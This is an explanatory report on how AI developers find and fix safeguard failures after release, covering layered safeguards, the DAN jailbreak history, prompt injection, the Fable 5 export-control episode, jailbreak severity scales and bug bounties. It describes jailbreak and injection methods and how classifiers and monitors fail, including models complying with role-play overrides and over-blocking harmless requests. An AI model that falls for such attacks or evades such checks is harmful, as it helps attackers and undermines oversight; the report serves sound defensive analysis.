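# Finding and fixing vulnerabilities in AI systems after release: bug bounties, public monitoring and rapid response

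## How safeguards on released AI systems work and fail

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that developers train on huge amounts of text until they can plausibly continue almost any text. The training that lets a model explain how vaccines work also lets it help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to stop people from misusing the system, and they release their models knowing that the safeguards can fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on what was then the most capable model the company had broadly released, says that some jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) will probably exist for any model of this type. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which introduced the company's strictest protections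 up to then, makes a similar admission.

Developers keep looking for vulnerabilities after release. They pay outsiders for reports, watch forums where people share ways to bypass safeguards, search their own traffic and attack their own systems, then change whatever let an attack through. Much of this comes from software security. Anthropic, for instance, followed the practice of firms with high-value software when it set up a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities.

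### One harmful request, layer by layer

The first safeguard against a harmful request, such as one for practical help with growing a dangerous virus, is the model's own training. Developers show a model many harmful requests together with safe responses, until it declines such requests by itself. OpenAI takes its examples from real traffic, synthetic conversations and mixtures of the two, and it also trains the model against known styles of attack. For accounts it considers risky, the company switches its model Astra to a stricter setting that also refuses many ambiguous requests. Trained refusal stops many harmful requests, but some get through. On a set of jailbreak prompts asking for forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

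Classifiers back up the model's training. They are separate AI systems that scan requests or answers and block the harmful ones. An input classifier checks the user's message, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it. Anthropic built its classifiers by listing which uses it prohibits, which touch on the danger but may be allowed, and which are clearly fine. It then generated example conversations for each group and trained the classifiers on them. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, gives a Cisco researcher's example of this kind of classifier, which lets through a question about mustard but stops one about mustard gas.

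OpenAI arranges the same idea in two tiers to save computation. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. Whatever it flags goes to a slower reasoning model, which classifies the answer by type of threat and blocks high-risk answers. Other classifiers track the numbers that the main model computes internally as it writes. If they detect a pattern that suggests a harmful answer, the system stops showing new text to the user until another check finishes. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic's system can allow, monitor or block cyber requests to Fable 5, a 2026 Claude model.

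Classifiers let through some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards switched on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the stricter safeguards also blocked more legitimate questions from students and working biologists, and the share of harmless requests that got an answer fell from 99% to 95.3%. SecureBio cautioned in an earlier assessment that the answers that get through differ a lot in how dangerous they are, so the 82.9% figure does not mean that one request in six yields something useful to an attacker.

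If the user gets an answer, Anthropic may still review the conversation later. It runs monitors over stored traffic, within the limits of its privacy and retention rules. These monitors perform better than the live classifiers because they can use more computation when nobody is waiting for a reply. However, they cannot stop an answer that has already gone out. Anthropic uses them to count how often something gets past the live classifiers, to find new jailbreaks, and to measure false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

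Catching misuse after some harmful answers have slipped through is still useful if attackers need repeated help to cause serious harm. Building a biological weapon takes a long time and often fails, so an attacker would need to keep returning for help with his particular failures. OpenAI gives this as its reason for worrying less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards. Anthropic likewise does not try to block single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. The assumption that attackers need repeated help is plausible for weapons that require months of laboratory work. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where one answer may supply the missing piece, so OpenAI's plans for cyberattacks also cover isolated failures that enable an important step in a severe attack.

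The last layer of safeguards acts on user accounts. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag suspicious activity, and trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context. They may dismiss the flag, escalate the case or ban the user, along with any other accounts the person holds. Users can appeal. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible threat to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Users see little of this process. The effects listed on OpenAI's help pages are a warning, a blocked answer, a chat that the user cannot share and, in a very limited set of cases, a ban.

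### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary software flaws

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. In a harmless case from the early days of ChatGPT, users told the chatbot to play a character free of all rules, then asked when machines would outgrow human control. ChatGPT normally declined to speculate in this way, but it answered 11:11 a.m. on 21 December 2045. The users had only added role-play to an ordinary question, and the model's training did not cover that role-play.

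In a prompt injection the user is the victim. The attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will process on somebody else's behalf. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One applicant hides a line of text in his CV telling the system to approve him for interview, and the model follows it. (Usage varies here. OpenAI also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when users themselves try to override a developer's instructions.)

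An ordinary software flaw sits in the conventional code around the model, such as the login page, the billing system or the database of saved chats. For example, if a search box for old conversations passes whatever the user types straight to the database, someone could type a database command instead of a search word and read other people's chats. Security engineers call this SQL injection, after the language programs use to communicate with databases, and have known about it for nearly thirty years.

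Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix because, as David C explains, they receive instructions and data as one run of text and predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can train a model to give some parts of the text more weight, or mark the parts that are only data, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C warns in particular against filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording. He recommends limiting the damage instead. For example, a model that processes a stranger's email should have no more power over the company's systems than the stranger has.

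Jailbreaks are hard to fix cleanly. Developers can retrain a model, but this adjusts a vast set of numbers that all affect one another, and nobody can identify the ones responsible for the fault. Science News Explores' *'Jailbreaks' bring out the evil side of chatbots* gives an example of what can go wrong: a chatbot that has learned to refuse questions about how to kill may also refuse to explain how to kill a mosquito.

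Results also vary between attempts because models usually choose each token with some randomness, so an attack that fails once may work when repeated. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that is 14% for 15 attempts and 63% for 100. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each failure, and some attacks never work however often they are repeated.

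Because a model's responses vary randomly, an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, ran 1,810 selected prompt injections against Astra and put the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at 8.5%, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the same reason, if a developer runs a reported attack once and the model refuses, that is little evidence that the vulnerability is fixed.

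### The first shared jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users soon began to test its limits. Within a month, somebody had posted a long prompt on Reddit that told the chatbot to play a character named DAN, short for "do anything now". The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) traces the prompt to a 22-year-old student, though Know Your Meme, a website about internet trends, credits a different user with the first guide, dated 15 December. Within days some users found that the prompt no longer worked, and others posted reworded versions that did, calling them DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023 they had reached DAN 5.0, a game in which the chatbot lost points whenever it broke character.

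OpenAI was probably fixing these vulnerabilities one by one, but this is an inference, as the company declined to comment on DAN. Its technology chief had told the newspaper that updates went out weekly, and users inferred the fixes from prompts that stopped working.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest record of the period. It covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts that 803 accounts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, websites that collect prompts, and open datasets. Of these accounts, 79% shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the collecting websites an average of about 23 days later. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, possibly because members had asked each other in comments to keep the prompts off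 public sites to avoid detection.

Shen and colleagues also measured how well OpenAI's countermeasures worked. They ran their test prompts against the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023, and about 71% of them now succeeded less than a tenth of the time. OpenAI had evidently added protection without announcing it. The researchers then changed a few words in the most effective prompts. The success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.517 with 1% of the words altered, to 0.778 with 5%, and to 0.857 with 10%. The new protection apparently depended heavily on the wording of attacks already in circulation. These rates do not measure grave danger, though, because the study's forbidden questions included requests for legal opinions and political campaign material as well as for malware.

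Meanwhile, attackers were learning to automate jailbreaks. In July 2023, researchers showed that a program could generate strings of apparent gibberish that, when added to the end of a prompt, made many chatbots comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Developers soon found ways to block these strings, but a University of Maryland team then built a tool that wrote jailbreaks in readable sentences, which are much harder to filter out.

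### The repair cycle

A vulnerability in a released AI system goes through roughly the same stages whether a hobbyist or a hired expert finds it, and the rest of this report covers those stages in order.

| Step | What happens | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone finds a technique that works, or the developer's monitors flag one | Everyone, if the finder posts it; otherwise only the finder or the developer |
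| Report | The finder sends the developer the technique and a record of the conversation | Finder and developer |
| Confirmation | The developer's staff try to reproduce the attack | Developer |
| Rating | They estimate how much harm it makes possible and how easily | Some criteria are public; individual ratings mostly are not |
| Repair | They retrain a classifier or the model, or restrict accounts | Developer; users may notice that a prompt has stopped working |
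| Check | They rerun the old attack and variations on it | Developer, with summaries in some safety reports |
| Disclosure | The developer or the finder publishes an account | Everyone |

In July 2026, Anthropic opened a channel for security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, using HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for many firms. At the same time, it published a draft scheme for rating the severity of jailbreaks, because the industry had no agreed one. Quartz (2026) reported that a jailbreak scores higher under the scheme if it unlocks more capability, covers a wider range of tasks, or is easier for attackers to use or for others to discover.

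Only the developer sees some stages, so the evidence for them is what it chooses to report. In 2025 Anthropic said it aimed to fix vulnerabilities in "days to weeks", depending on the threat. OpenAI asks the outside firms it hires for full records of their attacks so that its staff can reproduce them, and it tracks which findings it has dealt with. Before releasing Astra, it also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found no material backsliding, but its automated search for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development. OpenAI added mitigations and kept testing them against adapted attacks.

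OpenAI does not state how many jailbreaks that search found or how long each stayed open. Its public account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report and leaves out details that attackers could use. The company's leadership relied on the internal report when deciding that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

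## What counts as a vulnerability, and how serious it is

When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, saying they are not discrete bugs that engineers can directly fix. It later offered money for universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of forbidden requests, in high-risk areas such as biology.

CVE, the public register of software flaws, gives each flaw a number so that a program's maker and the companies that run it can be sure they mean the same one. OpenAI is among the organisations that may assign these numbers. Its policy for doing so (OpenAI, 2025) covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. The policy still excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. OpenAI asks people to report both through other channels, though it files them under the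 name "AI model safety vulnerabilities".

A CVE number would do little for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, because people mainly use these numbers to find out which update to install. OpenAI generally assigns none to flaws on its servers, which it fixes itself. But outsiders also use the CVE register to look up how many flaws a product has had and how serious they were, and it has no such list for jailbreaks of ChatGPT.

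### Whether a jailbreak is a bug

OpenAI's 2023 reason contains two claims, that jailbreaks are not discrete and that engineers cannot directly fix them. The first claim holds up well. A programmer can point to the line of code that allows an SQL injection, but a jailbreak has no such line, and the 2023 study of shared prompts found that small changes of wording produce new versions of it. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the research nonprofit FAR.AI found 448 distinct universal jailbreaks of xAI's Grok 4.5 by combining techniques from a list of more than 60 that were already public. Grok 4.5 probably does not have 448 separate faults, because many of the combinations must exploit the same few gaps, but nobody knows how many gaps there are.

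The claim that engineers cannot fix jailbreaks is weaker, because developers can at least block a particular jailbreak after somebody reports it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique almost every time. But developers cannot fix all jailbreaks for good. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article by a security practitioner, describes a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute. Vassilev extended Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal systems in mathematics, and concluded that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof establishes that some successful prompt always remains, but not that anyone will find it easily or that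 it will unlock anything dangerous.

Software engineers have worked under a similar limit for decades. They accept that programs will always have flaws, but they still find, rank and repair them. The more important difference is that blocking a jailbreak usually means blocking some honest requests too, whereas closing an SQL injection hole takes nothing away from honest users.

Microsoft defines a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail, as Kumari reports in *Explained* for the Business Standard. On this view, the vulnerability is in the safeguard, and the jailbreak exploits it. Whether something counts as a vulnerability then depends on what the developer meant the safeguard to stop. For example, people sometimes trick Claude into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives it. Anthropic does not treat this as a failure, because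 it publishes those instructions itself.

This definition is workable, but it lets the developer decide what counts as a failure. A company that tries to block very little will have few vulnerabilities under it. Calling something a vulnerability is therefore less informative than estimating the harm it makes possible, and the rest of the dispute has been about that estimate.

### The safety margin and the three kinds of jailbreak

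Lines are hard to draw in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. It prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water system. It also blocks what it calls high-risk dual use, which includes breaking into networks and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Professional testers do this every day with the owner's permission, but a classifier cannot determine from a request whether the owner has agreed, so Anthropic plans to keep blocking such work until it can better control who gets access.

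Low-risk dual use, which leans towards defence, includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Benign use includes debugging, installing patches and analysing malware. Flaw-finding appears in two of the four groups, depending on what other companies' models can do. It counts as high-risk if only Fable 5 could find the flaw, and as low-risk if widely available models could find it too.

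Anthropic's classifiers block harmful requests and also a band of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. If a classifier errs slightly, the request it lets through most likely comes from this band and does no damage. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch and expected users to find this frustrating. The Resilient Cyber article gives an example. While writing about jailbreaks, the writer asked Fable 5 to find recent literature on the subject, and the system moved him to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

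Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how far past the margin they reach. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers only for requests inside the margin, or sometimes in the ambiguous zone just beyond it. For example, it might persuade the model to look for a familiar kind of flaw in a program when the classifier would have blocked the request out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one harmful behaviour, such as writing one kind of exploit. A universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, so an attacker could use the same technique to break into a network, steal its data and then write the ransomware.

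Anthropic typically rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do. But one answer can be enough for a cyberattack, for example if a narrow jailbreak made a model reveal an unknown, critical flaw in software that millions of computers run. Anthropic's rating scheme therefore allows staff to raise the severity of such a case.

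The word "universal" has no settled meaning either. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if it works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) gives the example of DAN, a prompt that people could attach to almost any question. FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity. A technique that worked on 70% of them would not qualify, though it would be almost as useful to an attacker.

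These definitions affect what a developer can claim. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic stated that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. A month later, FAR.AI searched for one and found none on Fable 5 or on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Both findings can be true because FAR.AI tried only documented techniques, and it describes its result as a floor. CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long multi-step tasks within days. Whether this jailbreak should count as universal depends on how many kinds of task it unlocked, which CNAS does not report.

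### The Fable 5 case

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards.

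Within days, according to CNAS, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic describes only Amazon's finding. The Amazon researchers' prompts got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. CNAS writes that Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and shut off access. On 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States. No government had used such powers to restrict an AI model before.

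The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic described the problem as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had only verbal evidence, while the administration said that a highly credible trusted partner had reported it.

The government had serious grounds for concern. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and outsiders had bypassed them in three days. Officials could not tell from a few examples how much of the model's ability the technique gave access to. The Amazon researchers had obtained fairly ordinary results, but someone with worse intentions might have used the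 same technique to ask for much more. If it gave access to the model's full abilities, each day of delay could give criminals dangerous exploits that nobody could take back. Waiting for better evidence also meant relying on Anthropic, which would lose money if it had to withdraw the product.

The exploit code strengthens the government's case. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should refuse, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Its list makes an exception for flaws that other models can find, but not for exploits that other models can write. Testers routinely write short demonstrations that a flaw is real, which are much less serious than a working attack on somebody's network. Still, under a strict reading of Anthropic's own rules, at least one of Amazon's results was more serious than "minor" suggests.

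Critics of the directive replied that the Amazon researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work. One critic, Katie Moussouris, a security specialist known for her work on bug bounties, had seen parts of the report and discussed it on a podcast. The critics argued that asking a model to fix code also means asking it to find what is wrong with the code. A model that may repair flaws but not identify them is of little use to a defender, and the demonstration code lets the defender confirm that the flaw is real. Anthropic adds that security researchers and the US government have long held that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm.

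Anthropic then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon and testing whether weaker models could do the same tasks as Fable 5. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic names, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

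This comparison is the best public evidence on the dispute, and it strongly supports the critics. If a Chinese model could do the same work, blocking foreigners' access to Fable 5 did not stop them from using AI to do it. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and does not describe how. Its announcement does not make clear whether the weaker models had to find flaws somewhere in a large program or only spot them in short passages of code that contained them, which is much easier. The test also covered only the results Amazon had obtained, while the officials worried more about results that nobody had yet tried to obtain.

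Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had just found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws, so blocking this behaviour in Fable 5 takes little away from users or attackers. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, so it is hard to judge whether the fix is worthwhile.

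The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic does not say that CAISI verified the 99% figure, although Resilient Cyber interprets its statement that way. The government allowed Mythos 5 back for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

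### How the severity scales work

Software security has used a common severity rating, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for nearly two decades. It rates flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic borrowed the idea for its July 2026 draft scale, which it wrote with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

Anthropic calls the draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. A finding gets a score on four separate axes:

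- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has, with a top score of 4 for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth measures how many different targets and types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill it takes to get from the known technique to a working attack.
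- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

Capability gain reflects the skill a jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization reflects how little skill and effort the jailbreak takes to use. A jailbreak that takes weeks of clever prompting but yields an attack that would impress a professional hacker scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. One that works for anybody at the first attempt but produces only what a beginner could find in a textbook scores the reverse. Unreliable output also lowers capability gain, because if only a few of the model's many suggested attacks work, the attacker still needs an expert to pick them out.

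The scorer starts with capability gain. If that is zero, the finding gets CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to use. Otherwise the scorer adds up the four numbers and uses a table to convert the sum into a level. Staff may not lower that level, but they may raise it, for example if the model has revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another one that is still open.

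In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four dimensions. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

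| Dimension | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools already offer | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and does not adapt to others | Works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a highly knowledgeable person to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
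| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The framework measures severity by capability gain and scope, and likelihood by ease of deployment and ease of discovery, then combines the two into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also limits how high or low the rating can go. A jailbreak that offers nothing new cannot be rated high just because it is easy to use, and one that unlocks the model's full abilities cannot be rated very low just because it is hard to find. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that the developer should deal with it under its usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

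An older formula from 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws that belongs to Mozilla, measures something else. It rests on four fractions, and 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines them as follows:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

"Vendors" and "models" are the shares of tested companies and models on which the technique works, "subjects" is the share of forbidden topics to which it transfers, and "fidelity" is the average quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, transfers to 2 of 3 subjects and has 80% fidelity, which gives 6.95. A jailbreak that works perfectly on every subject but on only one of those 10 models scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.30 + 0.30), or 6.65. It ranks lower even if that model is the most dangerous in the world. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents the formula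 as a common language for comparing jailbreak tactics. The formula suits a buyer who wants techniques that carry over from one company to the next, but it would not have helped anyone decide what to do about Fable 5.

### Scoring the Amazon report

The Forum has not published a rating for the Amazon report, and the scores below are the author's own. The author also invented the universal jailbreak in the other two rows. It makes a model as capable as Mythos 5 behave as if it had no safeguards when finding flaws or writing malware. Its discoverers spent a lot on computing to find it, using it takes some skill, and they have told only the developer.

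| Case (author's own scoring) | Capability gain | Capability scope | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's report on Fable 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Invented universal jailbreak, still secret | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| The same jailbreak after someone posts a ready-made prompt | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Amazon's technique scores 0 for capability gain if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. It worked on several vulnerabilities, but apparently only for finding flaws and demonstrating one of them, so it scores 1 for scope. Any score for ease of deployment is a guess. If the critics are right that the researchers asked for little more than a code repair, a novice could do the same but would still have to turn the results into an attack. The technique scores 2 for ease of discovery because researchers found it within three days, and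 reportedly at more than one company, though nobody had published it.

Simply adding the scores gives 5 and 7, which are too close for two such different cases. The Forum's special treatment of capability gain corrects this by keeping the Amazon report at the bottom of the scale and the secret universal jailbreak well above it. The Amazon report would also be rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's draft scale.

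The correction also means that the Amazon report's rating depends almost entirely on its score for capability gain. On 12 June nobody had yet compared Fable 5's results with those of weaker models. An official who knew only that a bypass had produced exploit code, from a model that shares its abilities with Mythos 5, could not have ruled out a capability gain of 2 or even 3. So neither scale would have settled the argument that day. But with either one, both sides would have known to run the comparison with weaker models first, and that could probably have taken much less than two weeks.

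### A baseline that moves

Capability gain compares a jailbreak with the other tools an attacker could use at the time, so a jailbreak's rating can fall as those tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the finding would have rated as severe. The same finding today would rate zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

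Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can easily get elsewhere is a sensible way for a developer to decide which report to deal with first, because blocking something easily available elsewhere protects few people. However, these scores can become outdated. A jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain this year may score 0 in two years without anyone having fixed it, and a reader who sees only one of the two scores will be misled.

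Because the baseline moves, a company that releases a strong model with weak safeguards can also lower the severity score of every comparable jailbreak at its competitors. In the Forum's example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic scores low because the attacker could buy that service on the black market or ask a model with fewer safeguards. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5, about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If what a jailbroken Grok can do counts as widely available, many jailbreaks of the better-defended models add nothing beyond the baseline. Each developer could then truthfully rate its own jailbreaks as minor while the total danger to the public grew. A government that cares about total risk should track how fast the baseline rises, as well as how far each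 jailbreak exceeds it.

### Whether jailbroken models lose ability

A jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Attackers often disguise a request with odd spellings, coded language or an elaborate story, which the model has to interpret before it can do the task. In 2025 Anthropic took the view that many jailbreaks make a model less useful in this way. If so, few jailbreaks would give an attacker the full abilities of the unprotected model, and scorers could reasonably assume some loss of ability whenever they lacked a direct test.

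Research from 2026 found instead that jailbroken frontier models, the most capable available, keep their abilities. That undermines the assumption for the models that matter most. It is now safer to assume that a universal jailbreak of such a model gives access to roughly what the model can do without safeguards, a 3 on the Forum's scale, until someone shows otherwise. Amazon's technique can still score 0 because what it unlocked was modest.

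### What the scales leave out, and who does the scoring

Both cyber scales rate the technique without considering where it is used. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot with the same jailbreak of a model that can act by itself on a company's production systems. The prompt may be identical, but the chatbot's failure produces an embarrassing conversation, while the other model's failure could stop the business. Kumari reports that Microsoft would similarly judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique. CNAS comes closer to this approach than Anthropic or the Forum. One of its four proposed axes, depth, records whether a jailbreak survives only one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out on its own.

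Security teams learned slowly that CVSS severity scores alone are a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. A score reflects how bad a flaw could be in theory and ignores whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. According to Resilient Cyber, researchers found that teams that choose what to repair by CVSS severity alone do no better than teams that choose at random, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a decision procedure that considers more context. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days.

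None of the four scores in the jailbreak scales measures whether attackers are already using a jailbreak, although the most severe class in Anthropic's account includes jailbreaks already being used against power grids or banks. Developers of hosted models are in a good position to add such a measure because they can search their own traffic for the technique, whereas software companies rarely see attacks on their customers' machines.

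Anthropic's draft scale has a related gap in how it scores discoverability. A technique scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even though others may find it independently. In June, several companies reportedly got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of each other. A jailbreak that two teams find independently should score higher than 0.

Developers have an interest in low severity scores, which justify slower repairs and calmer headlines, and the two most prominent scales come from developers. Anthropic published its draft weeks after an incident that the draft would rate at zero, but this does not show that the company shaped the scale to fit. CNAS had proposed on 26 June, before Anthropic published anything similar, that assessors treat already-available capabilities as less severe. However, CNAS made this one of four considerations, and only Anthropic and the Forum allow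 it to override the others. The rule against lowering a CJS level helps a little, since managers cannot lower a rating once staff have calculated it, but they could still influence the four judgements behind it.

Resilient Cyber would put an independent body in charge of the scale, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards and is already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws (the article's author is a founding member of that project). CNAS would go further and have CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on models from across the industry and rate it. Government testers could check a developer's claim that weaker models do the same thing, and they have less reason to understate how serious a jailbreak is, though they may have reasons to overstate it. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls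 in June, and a later finding of zero capability gain would have embarrassed its superiors.

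## Bug bounties for AI models

AI developers have adapted the software industry's bug bounties to encourage people to find and report jailbreaks. Their programmes differ in which failures count, how much they pay, who may enter, what test a finding must pass, who judges it, and how much the finder may say about it afterwards.

A bounty differs from a contest and from hired red-teaming. In a contest, people compete for a fixed pot of prizes between fixed dates. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one that opened in October 2026 with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Entrants used prompt injections to try to hijack AI agents, which are systems that browse the web or take other actions for a user. In hired red-teaming, the developer chooses the testers and pays for their time even if they find nothing, whereas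 a bounty hunter who finds nothing usually earns nothing. With a bounty, the developer therefore gets a lot of searching for little money, but it does not know how hard anybody searched unless it measures this itself.

### Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives the programme's rules as of March 2026. Researchers apply through a form, and those accepted get an invitation on HackerOne and sign a nondisclosure agreement. They get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model, with the same classifiers that protect the public version, and may use it only for authorised attacks. Anthropic also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

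Participants receive a set of harmful questions about biology and look for a single technique that gets detailed answers to them. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale, up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. It decides on awards according to its "sole criteria and discretion".

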